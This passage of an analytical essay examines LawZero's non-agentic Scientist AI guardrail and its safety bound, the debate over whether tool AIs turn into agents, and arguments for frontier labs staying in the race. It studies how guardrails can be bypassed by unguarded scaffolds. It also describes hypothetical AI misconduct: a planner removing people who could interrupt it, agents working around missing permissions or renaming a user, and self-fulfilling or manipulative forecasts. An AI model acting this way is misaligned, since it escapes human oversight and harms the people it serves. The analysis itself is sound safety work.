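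Feedback can also enter through later versions. The design allows people to record what happened after deployment and include it in the data for a new training run. Bengio and colleagues argue that the current Predictor gets no reward for influencing those data, which is true of its own training. But a company would want to keep the design choices that pleased its customers. Over many versions, that could select for consequences even if every training run obeyed the rule.

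### One query from start to finish

LawZero illustrates the system with a query in which the user submits the statement that doing X, Y and Z will yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. Contextualization has processed the relevant sources long before the query. It treats a chemistry article's statement that a similar method works as a communication act, and a laboratory instrument's reading of a yield as a factual observation. The query is in factual form because the user wants to know whether the method works, not what a chemist would say about it.

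In LawZero's example, the Predictor gives the method a 55% chance of success. To help it reach that figure, the Explainer might propose the statement "X and Y react at room temperature". The Predictor might then give the statement a 60% probability and estimate that the method has an 85% chance of succeeding if the statement is true and 10% if it is false. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.55. A real calculation would use several such sets of statements.

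The Scaffold around the Predictor now has to decide whether to release the number. The system's designers have defined a harmful event H in advance, and the Scaffold asks the Predictor how likely H is if the user receives the answer and how likely it is if the user doesn't. It compares the two in log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

excess harm = logit Q(H | release the answer) − logit Q(H | withhold it)

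If the excess is at least α, a threshold the designers choose, the Scaffold returns "noprediction" instead of the number. LawZero supposes a 30% chance of harm after release. If the chance without release were 1%, the excess would be about 3.7, and a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer.

With a baseline of 29%, the excess would be only about 0.05, and the Scaffold would give the answer under the same threshold. The rule measures how much an answer adds to an existing danger, so it can allow an answer to a question about poison, even though that looks strange. Because the rule uses log-odds, it is also sensitive to rare disasters. An answer that raised the chance of a catastrophe from one in a million to ten in a million would have an excess of about 2.3, and the Scaffold would withhold it.

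The Predictor thus supplies both an answer and an estimate of how dangerous that answer is. If it badly underestimated the danger of an answer, the guardrail would fail for that answer.

### The safety bound

The paper's main result, Theorem 5.26, puts an upper bound on the chance that training produces a Predictor with this fault. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail, compared with withholding every answer, raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, over the whole period of use. They measure this risk with the ideal posterior Pₙ, so it covers only risks foreseeable from the available evidence.

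They then sort all possible Predictors into loss bands, each of which contains Predictors with roughly the same value of J. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training begins, when the network's weights are still random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. For every training step t, the theorem states that

probability that the Predictor at step t is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell

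If no band had more than one dangerous Predictor in a billion at the start, and training multiplied that share by at most a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one would be at most one in a million. This is because the share of dangerous Predictors within each band is at most C_bad × R_shell, and an average over bands can't exceed the highest value.

The argument depends on whether the two numbers are small. The theorem assumes that C_bad is finite, but it could still be enormous, and the bound would be worthless if the product of the two numbers were 1 or more. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly in practice.

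They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm would require many errors that fit together. They imagine a Predictor acting as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 dangerous messages for each of them. If one in a hundred Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

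The authors offer this only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. That is just as well, because a single mistaken belief could produce all 10,000 errors at once. A Predictor that had learned to treat warm, supportive language as harmless would misjudge the same kind of message for every user. An appendix allows for this with a more detailed bound on the dangerous share within a band B:

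share ≤ exp(K_B(t) + K_B^μ + log N_H(B) − d_B Ψ_B)

The last term makes the bound small. In it, d_B is roughly the number of ways in which Predictors in the band can differ, which is vast, and Ψ_B is how quickly harmful patterns become rarer as that number grows. The other three terms make the bound larger. N_H(B) counts the harmful patterns, K_B^μ is larger if the random starting weights favour them, and K_B(t) is larger if something that training can detect happens to point towards them. The paper predicts that these three will stay comparatively small, but adds that the protection can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions that the objective hardly penalises, as they might with the warm language.

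The argument about C_bad is that consequence-invariant training has no signal that leads towards dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. The design also requires a meaningful share of training questions to be about harm, so training penalises the Predictor for underestimating harm. Both points are sensible, but they don't rule out an accident, and developers have little experience to help them predict which accidents a new training method will produce.

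Researchers could test the claim that R_shell is small by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar values of J. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it. Researchers would also struggle to sample the most relevant bands, because almost no network with random weights predicts well enough to fall into the band where a useful Predictor ends up.

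A reader who distrusts C_bad can rely on a simpler result in another appendix. As computation grows, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and the guarded system becomes as safe as it would be with a guardrail that used the exact posterior. This result doesn't cover networks short of that limit, and every network that anyone could train is short of it. Neither result rules out the possibility that many answers, each under the threshold α, could add up to a serious harm. A developer would have to check or assume that they don't.

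### What the bound leaves out

The theorem covers only the danger that the Predictor itself behaves as if it had a hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues exclude errors caused by too little data or computation. They also exclude deliberate misuse, so the guarantee does not cover LawZero's own example of the poison query, though the guardrail might well block it. They assume that nobody has rigged the prior or the data, and leave open whether the guarantee would hold for several interacting Predictors.

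The most important exclusion is any agent that someone builds around the Predictor. A scaffold could carry out the first step of Karnofsky's agent by asking the Predictor how likely a goal G is after each possible action A:

A* = argmax over A of Q(G | do A)

Here "do A" means that someone carries out A. If the scaffold executes A*, the complete system is an agent, even if the Predictor is disinterested. The paper accepts this and proposes putting any agency in code that people can read and audit, which would at least make the goal visible. But a person who obtained the weights could write a different scaffold in an afternoon, without the guardrail, and a more accurate Predictor would make that agent more effective. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes agentic extensions as part of LawZero's current research.

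### Predictions that change what they predict

If a trusted AI announced that a bank would probably fail, its customers might withdraw their money and make the bank fail. A forecast of 5% might leave them calm and keep the true chance at 5%, while a forecast of 90% might start a run that raises the true chance to 90%. Both forecasts would be accurate, so accuracy alone gives no reason to choose between them, though the choice matters a great deal to the customers.

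Bengio and colleagues reply that the problem arises when the system publishes an answer and need not affect training. The Predictor treats the release of a forecast as an outside intervention and estimates what would follow, but training uses only the fixed data, so no reward flows back from the bank's fate. When the Scaffold comes to release a forecast q, it looks for one that remains correct after people have heard it:

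q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

Several values may satisfy this, as with the bank. The Scaffold then chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as taking the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. Sometimes no value satisfies it. For example, an employee who always tried to prove forecasts wrong might stay in her job if told she would probably resign, and resign if told she would probably stay. The Scaffold can then release the value that comes closest.

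The reply deals well with the danger that the Predictor learns to manipulate people to be right, but it doesn't make the forecast neutral. Whoever writes the rule that picks 5% over 90% is steering events, even if nearly everyone would approve. The design's advantage is that other people can read and dispute that rule.

### Whether a search for explanations is already agentic

Good scientists decide which idea to pursue and which experiment would settle it, and a system that did science as well as they do might need to plan in much the same way. The design removes agency from the Predictor but may bring it back through the Explainer, which already searches for useful statements.

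Bengio and colleagues don't answer this objection separately, but several of their replies bear on it. The Explainer aims to help explain a fixed data set, which no action in the world could change. It has a goal in a thin sense, like a program that searches for the shortest proof of a theorem. The Predictor also checks each statement the Explainer proposes and keeps no memory between queries, which makes it harder to sustain a plan across many queries.

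Training might still produce an inner optimiser, a process inside the network that pursues its own goal. The paper argues that either the optimiser's reasoning would have to appear in the Explainer's statements, where people could find it, or it would have to cause many coordinated errors, which the safety bound treats as rare. The paper admits that the network could hold beliefs that it never states. Getting a model to reveal everything it has learned is an unsolved problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge, and the paper claims to have solved only part of it.

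These replies work best for a system that searches among statements about old data. They are less reassuring once the system can look things up or run experiments, because its choice of what to do next then affects the world. The paper permits tool use only where it reduces error on the current query, and the results may serve only as context for that query. A component that learns to choose tools must define success as a better fit to the posterior. These rules are reasonable, but the objection matters most for a tool-using Scientist AI, and the paper leaves the design of that version to later work.

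### Whether it could compete

A system that only estimates probabilities may be less useful than one that acts, and customers might prefer the agent. Bengio and colleagues reply that the complete system can still search databases, call tools and gather information under the direction of the Scaffold or a person. But they rule out training the Predictor itself through interaction and feedback on results. This is a real sacrifice, because companies currently use this kind of training to teach models to carry out long jobs.

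They also argue that the design loses no knowledge. Contextualized data contain everything in the original text plus information about who said it, so an accurate Predictor could in principle reproduce a language model's next-word predictions with the same architecture, data and computation. They haven't tested this. The Explainer adds work for each difficult question, and contextualizing the data costs money.

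The Predictor would also have to be trained from scratch, because an ordinary language model has already learned to imitate people. The authors say adapting an existing model could still provide early evidence about the method. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio hopes a demonstration will persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of today's most advanced models. He says a guardrail AI must be at least as smart as the AI it watches. If so, an affordable but somewhat weaker Scientist AI would be of limited use against the most capable agents.

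### LawZero's funding and results

LawZero launched in June 2025 with funding from donors including the Future of Life Institute, Skype's founding engineer Jaan Tallinn, and Schmidt Sciences. BGR's *LawZero Will Be An 'Honest' AI That Protects You From Rogue Agents* put the amount at $30 million, while Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) put it at $40 million. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core parts of the system.

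LawZero may receive much more money from Canada and Germany, which announced up to CAD $300 million in September 2026. It plans to spend the money on researchers, computing infrastructure in Canada and an office in Berlin. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reported the sum as secured, but the announced figure is a maximum.

There is no sign yet of a working Scientist AI, and as of December 2026 there seem to be no published measurements of how accurate or safe one would be. LawZero's research list in late November 2026 contained conceptual papers and one set of experiments on existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. The models could often tell which sentence they had been processing when researchers disturbed their internal activity. That may matter for whether a model can detect that it is in training, but the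 experiments didn't test the Predictor, contextualization or the guardrail.

LawZero's plans are also in tension with a halt to general capability progress. Bengio told CBS News in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that he wants companies to stop developing ever more capable systems. His own project would need to match those systems in capability and would keep advancing as they did. He would presumably reply that intelligence without goals is a different kind of product, but that reply is incomplete because the theorem doesn't cover agents built around the Predictor.

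Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The products would monitor agents such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, estimate the chance that a proposed action would cause harm, and block it if the risk was too high. A reliable guardrail would make those agents safer to use, but it would also remove one reason for Anthropic and Google to stop building them.

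## The case that tools turn into agents

Karnofsky and Bengio both want to keep working out what to do separate from doing it. Their critics doubt that the separation would last. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, argued in 2012 that a planner good enough to be useful would raise most of the same problems as an agent. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people would replace tools with agents because agents are faster and learn better. If the critics are right, a company could pivot to tools, but its customers, rivals and engineers would all have reasons to turn those tools into agents.

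### Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky

Yudkowsky thought that "just make suggestions" sounded safe only because it was phrased in English, and that a program's safety depends on the mathematics it carries out. He did not claim that tools were the wrong choice.

In a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a few lines of code that score every possible action and report the best one. Yudkowsky replied that no useful planner can work like this, because there are far too many possible actions. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. A route planner can use a method such as A* search, which estimates how promising each partial route is and extends the best ones first. Faster versions guarantee only a route within a known factor of the best one.

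A planner therefore has to choose what to compute. For road maps, a programmer can write the rule for choosing, but harder problems need more than a fixed rule. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. Any position can be solved in at most 20 moves, but proving this took about 30 years, during which researchers studied the structure of the puzzle and wrote new programs that exploited it. A planner that improved on the best human solutions to such problems would have to do original research and write its own code.

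This shows that a strong planner makes choices, but not yet that it is dangerous. A* search also chooses which junction to examine next, without affecting anything on the roads. Nick Bostrom explained the danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Branwen quotes. If software can plan its own search, the plan might include acquiring more computers or getting rid of people who could interrupt it. Bostrom thought it would then be better to design the system as an agent from the start, so that its programmers could see more easily which criteria determined its output. A planner that writes and runs its own code is closer to being able to carry out such a plan than one that can only print text, which has no direct way to do so.

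Yudkowsky found the reporting step just as troublesome. The only justification for a move by the chess computer Deep Blue was a tree of billions of continuations. A planning program might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and its users might be unable to check for themselves that the protein would fold as predicted. They could require plans that people can understand, but the program would then have to choose an explanation, and somebody would have to decide what counts as a good one.

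If the program aims to give the user accurate beliefs, it may favour self-fulfilling forecasts. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a LessWrong commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The machine replies that he will certainly die soon, so he kills himself, and the disease is gone at no cost. If the program aims for good outcomes instead, it may tell the user something false because believing it would help. Bengio tries to escape this dilemma with fixed training data and explicit release rules. Yudkowsky might see these measures as support for his view that a safe tool takes the same specialised work as a safe agent.

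He listed four parts of Karnofsky's sketch that nobody had explained: how the program understands what the user wants, how it models the world, how it finds a plan without trying every possible one, and how it explains the result. An agent also needs the first three, so most of the work remains even without the "execute" step.

Language models have since made the first part look easier. In a 2023 LessWrong discussion, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, one contributor recalled a 2017 talk about how hard it would be to make a machine fill a cauldron without flooding the room. He thought that a robot running on a slightly improved language model would simply fill it, and stop if asked. This counts against Yudkowsky's expectations, but a system can understand an instruction without respecting its limits, as the break-ins of 2026 showed.

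Karnofsky answered that ordinary software had often handled these difficulties. Google Maps doesn't process roads the way a driver does, but its display lets a driver judge the result. Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps is far less complex than a human brain. The winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms and was already much harder to explain. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good interfaces that showed why it made its recommendations. Neither had the evidence to settle this question, which matters a great deal for Tool AI because a person who can't judge a recommendation provides little protection against a bad one.

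### The cost of waiting for a person

Yudkowsky also pointed out that most software acts without human approval. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture automatically, because human advice usually isn't worth the time and effort it takes to get.

Branwen makes this into an economic argument, using Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much a faster part speeds up a whole process. If a person takes up a share h of the total time, and everything else becomes k times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

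1 / (h + (1 − h) / k)

This factor can't exceed 1/h, however large k becomes. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, the program can never run more than twice as fast as it does now.

Keeping a person involved also slows the work by a larger factor as the machine improves. Suppose a job takes nine hours of machine work and one hour of human checking. Dropping the checker would save a tenth of the time. If the machine became 100 times faster, its part would take less than six minutes, and checking would take up about 92% of the total time. Without the checker, the company could then finish the job about 12 times faster.

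Some AI projects have already reached this point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions the translation of Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. A reviewer reading ten lines a minute would need more than 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work, to read that much code once.

Genewein and colleagues write that human feedback is slow and expensive, both in training and in later oversight, and that this pushes developers towards more autonomous systems. Most of the group work at Google DeepMind, so they are describing a pressure on their own employer. Agents that receive fewer corrections rely more on internal objectives, which makes them more likely to pursue intermediate goals in ways nobody intended. The researchers accept that a superhuman system doesn't have to be an agent, but they expect the systems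 with the greatest impact to be fully autonomous, because people have practical and economic reasons to remove human oversight.

Branwen argues that a slow human reviewer eventually stops catching enough mistakes to be worth keeping. His example is the history of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. In the early games, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players won by picking well among the computer's suggestions. By around 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The human contribution has since shrunk mostly to preparing opening moves.

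Chess is a somewhat favorable case for the machine, because the rules are fixed and everyone agrees on what winning means. A person who reviews a medical or military decision may know something about its purpose that the program doesn't. But the reviewer's skill may also fade. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of AI systems erodes the abilities that oversight requires. Their position paper draws on research into automation and human-computer interaction. They think better design can counteract this decline, and they want developers to give an overseer's needs as much weight as the agent's capability.

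Speed poses a similar problem for law. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that people struggle to monitor agents that work faster than humans and interact with one another. An emergency stop may come too late, and some actions can't be rolled back. Even where oversight works, it can be so burdensome that it defeats the purpose of an agent, which is to operate by itself.

### Recommenders that learn from their effects

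A tool can become something like an agent even if a person still takes the last step. YouTube once chose recommendations by predicting which video a user would watch next. It then adopted a system trained with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that accounts for a recommendation's later effects. According to Branwen, the work's lead author said in 2019 that this had brought YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, partly because the system could lead users "toward a different state".

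The new system still only displays suggestions, and the user still decides whether to click, so by that standard it is a tool. But its training rewards it for its effects on people, which Karnofsky's tool was meant to avoid. A developer could therefore build this system without breaking a promise that a human would always make the final choice.

Branwen even doubts that Google Maps, Karnofsky's own example, is purely a tool. Google almost certainly tests different versions on its users and keeps those that increase use or advertising revenue. Drivers follow the directions, which changes the traffic and therefore the data that Google collects. As a whole, this process maximises something and can act on the world. But the goal is Google's, and the route-finding code that Google selects to serve it hasn't acquired one of its own.

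### Why agents might learn better

Branwen's other argument is that agents will also be better at the work tools are supposed to do, such as answering questions and making predictions. This argument would apply even if human approval were instant and free.

He begins with what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can always decline to act. If T is the set of strategies open to a tool, A is the larger set open to an agent, and V(s) is how well strategy s performs, then

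max over s in A of V(s) ≥ max over s in T of V(s)

The best agent is therefore at least as good as the best tool. Branwen adds that the agent needs enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help. The inequality doesn't show how much better the agent would be, or how easy it would be to find the best one in the larger set. If V leaves out the harm an agent can do, the system with the highest V may not be the safest.

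His more substantial evidence is about how machines learn. A system can choose which parts of an input to focus on, how long to work on a problem, which examples to learn from and which experiments to run. Developers can also let one system choose another's settings or design. In each case, a system that chooses well can do better than one that treats everything alike.

A program that chooses its own training examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose it has to find the point on a line from 0 to 1 where labels change from "no" to "yes". With labels at random points, it needs roughly 100 to locate the boundary to within 0.01. If it can choose the points, it can request the label at the midpoint, discard the half that can't contain the boundary, and repeat, which takes only seven labels. For ten times the precision, it needs about 1,000 random labels or ten chosen ones. Most real problems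 are less tidy, but the principle still applies, since many examples add nothing to what a system has already learned.

Acting can also reveal situations that nobody has recorded. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from human games, then played against itself, which Branwen says took it from professional to superhuman strength. Programs that only imitate human games can fail badly against an absurd strategy, because good players never use it and so it doesn't appear in the data. Similarly, a recording of a robot arm's random movements will contain hardly any successful grips, while an arm that tries its best guess and learns from the result can improve with each attempt.

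Branwen's argument uses "agent" too broadly. Language models use a mechanism called attention to choose which words in a text matter most for the next prediction. Branwen counts this as a kind of action, but it happens entirely inside the computation and can't affect anybody. Choosing examples from a fixed collection is nearly as harmless, and AlphaGo's games against itself took place in a simulator. A developer could allow all of these, forbid the system to act in the world, and still keep much of the advantage that Branwen describes.

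The developer would lose the ability to have the system learn directly from real experiments and real users. A person could still run each experiment the tool suggested and type in the result. The tool would learn as much from each experiment, but more slowly, which means that much of the remaining disadvantage is again delay. Feedback from users is harder to replace, because when a system is rewarded for how people respond to it, its effects on them become part of what it optimizes.

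### A loop around a question-answerer

The scaffold that turns a question-answering model into an agent can be a few lines long. In outline, it does this:

```
history = empty
repeat:
    step = ask the model: given this goal and this history, what comes next?
    if step is "finished": stop
    result = carry out step
    add step and result to history
```

Suppose a piece of software repeatedly prompts a model for the next step and carries out each answer, with the goal of making a faulty program pass its tests. The model first suggests running the tests, so the software runs them and records which one failed. The model then suggests a change to one line, and the software edits the file. On the next round the tests pass, the model answers "finished", and the loop ends. The model has only answered three or four questions about what to do next, but the software has changed the program by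 acting on those answers.

The same model would be a tool again if the software showed each step to a person and waited instead of carrying it out. The two systems differ by one line of code, which a customer could change the same day. Bengio's safety theorem does not cover this kind of scaffold.

In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) define agency in a way that helps separate the system from the model. A system has "functional agency" if it generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions relate to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. A thermostat does not qualify because it never adapts. They attribute modest agency to a language model, which has learned correlations between prompts and responses and adjusts to the text in its context without changing its weights. Software tools let the model act and observe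 the results. They argue that the complete system can then have more agency than any of its parts.

The loop carries out whatever the model proposes, including steps no sensible person would approve. Miehling and colleagues describe a simulated workplace in which an agent couldn't find the user it was looking for, so it gave another user that person's name. A human approving each step would probably have rejected the change.

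So the loop makes the complete system an agent, but it doesn't show that the model has goals of its own. The same model might work towards the opposite goal if given that instead. Functional agency means choosing how to pursue a goal that someone has specified, so a system can have it without setting its own goals. The model runs only when the software calls it, and the activity ends if the software stops calling it.

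Two identical loops could contain different models. One might have learned only to predict text, while the other might have gone through reinforcement learning inside such loops, with rewards for finishing the job. Both could repair the program in the same way. If Bengio is right about where goal-seeking comes from, the rewarded model would be more likely to work around an obstacle, such as a missing permission, though the pure predictor might do the same by imitating people. Branwen took this danger more seriously after seeing how well GPT-3 could imitate an agent just by predicting text.

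A pivot away from agency therefore has to address both training and loops. A ban on loops would leave goal-seeking models available to anyone who ignored it, and a change in training would not stop customers from writing loops.

Genewein and colleagues go further and count a question-answering system as an agent even without a loop. Its actions are the words it prints, which give it only limited control over the world. If it aims to reduce its future prediction error, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable or to steer its users towards easier questions. Bengio's training method is meant to remove that incentive, but the warning is harder to dismiss for systems trained on user feedback.

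### From chat models to agents

Karnofsky expected tools to be the normal form of AGI, and in early 2023 he looked fairly prescient. Language models began as text predictors, and companies sold them as chat models that answered questions and left the user to act. They had become more general than any earlier AI without first becoming agents, so broad ability evidently didn't require much agency.

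In the 2023 LessWrong discussion *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, one contributor already questioned how long this would last. The contributor credited Karnofsky with making such a prediction so early, but thought Branwen's was proving more accurate, because people were turning generative models into agents as fast as they could for the money.

METR's measurements show how quickly agents improved after that. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives estimates of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

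These numbers are less solid than they look. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, though a 20% cut would still leave GPT-5 at nearly three hours. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the latest figure is a lower bound. A 50% success rate is also poor by the standards of most jobs. A company would need a much higher rate to leave an agent unsupervised, and the tasks an agent could do at that rate would be shorter.

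Businesses have followed. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The adoption figure covers only large firms and doesn't measure how much the agents do without approval. Many of those firms may still have a person check every important step.

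Training has also moved in the direction Branwen predicted. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year, the later stages of training, which often consist of reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have begun to use as much computation as pretraining, or more. Developers evidently think that practice at tasks improves their models enough to be worth paying for.

The record favours Branwen's view that tools turn into agents. The period in which the most capable general models were mainly tools lasted perhaps two or three years. The record is less clear on his claim that agents beat tools economically, since the profit figures haven't changed and companies may be buying agents in the hope of savings that have yet to appear. We also don't know what would have happened if a leading developer had put the same money into better tools, because none did.

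### Changing the incentives

Branwen acknowledges that regulation, fear of rare disasters, and worries about many machines failing at once could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks the pressure to adopt them would remain. Laws, such as the liability rules Aguirre proposes, can counter that pressure.

Suppose a human check costs a company $20 per decision and reduces the chance of a $100,000 accident from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. The check prevents $90 of expected harm per decision. Under strict liability the company would have to pay for that harm, so it would keep the check. If victims could prove fault only one time in ten, the check would save the company $9, and it would be cheaper to let the agent act alone.

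By the same calculation, the law's effect could fade as agents improve. If a better agent had only a one in 10,000 chance of causing the accident by itself, even a perfect checker would prevent no more than $10 of expected harm, and strict liability would no longer justify paying $20 for the check. That may be a good outcome for ordinary accidents, but liability is too weak an incentive where catastrophes are concerned, so the government would have to require the check directly.

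A law requiring human approval can also lead to a reviewer who approves everything. Branwen sees signs of this in the US military's drone programme, where the air force has struggled to recruit and keep enough pilots and the pressure of operations seems to be eroding their control. A rule that requires only a human signature would be easy to satisfy this way, so an effective rule would also have to give the reviewer enough time and information to refuse.

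Countries compete with each other, as companies do. Genewein and colleagues expect economic and military rivalry to work against restrictions in any one country, and development could move to places with weaker rules. But they think large, visible accidents could change public opinion and the law enough to make further scaling politically or commercially impossible, even if it remained technically possible. A few bad accidents may therefore weaken the pressure towards autonomy.

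None of these arguments shows that a tool must become an agent. Yudkowsky's shows that a powerful tool is hard to build safely, and Branwen's shows that someone who chooses a tool usually gives something up. A company could accept that loss, as Drexler's separate services would sometimes require, or find work where customers want a person to decide. But the loss grows as agents improve, and any competitor willing to remove the human can take the company's business.

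## The case for staying at the frontier

A developer that pivots leaves the frontier, the small group of companies with the most capable models, while the others carry on. People who think it should stay give three reasons. The first is that a cautious company that left would hand the lead to less cautious ones. The second is that delay would mean lost lives and wealth. The third is that AI may be an ordinary technology, with no threshold beyond which it becomes too dangerous to build. All three are hard to hold at once, because a careful company at the frontier matters most if AI is dangerous in the way that the third reason denies.

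### Influence from inside the race

In the second of his essays on pacing, Amodei argues that the chance of disaster from AI isn't fixed, but depends on how developers build it. Whether a model helps somebody build a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trained it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the company is willing to hold it back. Since several companies can build powerful AI anyway, he thinks a company that makes these choices well lowers the total risk compared with a world without that company.

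Amodei calls this mechanism a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and competition for staff gives them a reason to. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few recruits do this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

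He distinguishes this claim about influence from the argument for rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He says the influence is strongest for the leading company but doesn't depend on leading. He also concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field", so Anthropic adds to the speed it wants to reduce.

There is some evidence of this influence. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI soon made the same promise. But the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the whole industry that summer, and OpenAI might have done something similar without Anthropic's example.

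Safety research gives a careful company another reason to stay. In his September essay, Amodei says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying them to learn about dangerous AI to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He considers current models a "gold mine" for such research, and thinks an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the risk. A developer that pivoted could keep studying its old models, but they would resemble frontier models less and less. It could ask frontier developers for access to theirs, as METR does, but it would then depend on their permission.

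In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade because he believes even the best practices are inadequate. He also notes that Amodei promises to stop if he concludes that AI can't be built safely, but that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find that out in time.

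A company that gave up AGI might still influence OpenAI through recruiting. If talented researchers turned down OpenAI because they preferred such a company, OpenAI would presumably notice. But they would have to be people OpenAI wanted to hire, and many of those want to work on the most capable models.

### The letter on pacing

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. By early August the letter had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026).

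The signatories are mainly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over more of the work of designing their successors. They say the world lacks the means to slow this down deliberately, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to create those means. They don't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they don't want a pause but want to be able to slow down later.

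The letter concerns how fast all the companies advance together and does not propose narrow systems. A developer could sign it while planning to build AGI at whatever speed the companies eventually agreed on. Mowshowitz still endorsed it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and wrote that it increased his hope that humanity would survive.

Experts told Nolan that the companies want common rules because none of them can credibly slow down alone. A company that tried would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. They therefore want a neutral, government-backed body to apply the same rules to everyone at the same time and verify compliance.

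Companies have slowed down alone for short periods. OpenAI paused training after its incidents, and Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks. The LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling that delay very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A pivot has no end date, so a company that pivoted would lose any such lead.

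### How much one exit would slow progress

Suppose a developer supplies a share s of all progress at the frontier. When it leaves, its rivals replace a fraction d of that contribution, because they can hire its researchers, win its customers and rent computers that it no longer needs. Progress then slows by

s × (1 − d)

If s is 0.25 and d is 0.8, the exit slows progress by 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, or 5%. All the numbers in this calculation are illustrative, since nobody has measured s or d. A milestone that was two years away would arrive about five weeks late, which is a small delay to gain by giving up a leading AI company.

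The result depends heavily on d. If rivals could replace only half of the lost work, the slowdown would be 12.5%. A developer can influence d by how it leaves. If it keeps its staff and chips working on bounded systems, its rivals can't use them, but if it closes its general research division and gives up its computer leases, d could be close to one.

The same formula applies to safety research. Suppose the developer supplies 40% of the safety work on frontier models, and its rivals would replace half of that work if it left. Its exit would cut safety work by 20% while slowing general progress by only 5%. This is the strongest numerical form of the participation argument, and it applies only to a company that does far more than its share of useful safety work.

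The formula assumes that everyone else's plans stay the same. But a company that gave up the pursuit of AGI at great cost would be telling its rivals, and the public, that it believed its own warnings. If rivals slow their work by a fraction b as a result, and there is a probability p of a new law that slows everyone by a fraction g, the expected speed, as a share of the original, is

(1 − s(1 − d)) × (1 − b) × (1 − pg)

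| What the exit changes, with s = 0.25 and d = 0.8 | Expected speed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.95 | 5% slower |
| Rivals take the warning seriously and slow by 10% | 0.95 × 0.90 | 14.5% slower |
| A 10% chance of a law that halves the speed | 0.95 × 0.95 | About 10% slower |
| Both of these | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 | About 19% slower |
| Rivals see an opening and speed up by 10% | 0.95 × 1.10 | 4.5% faster |

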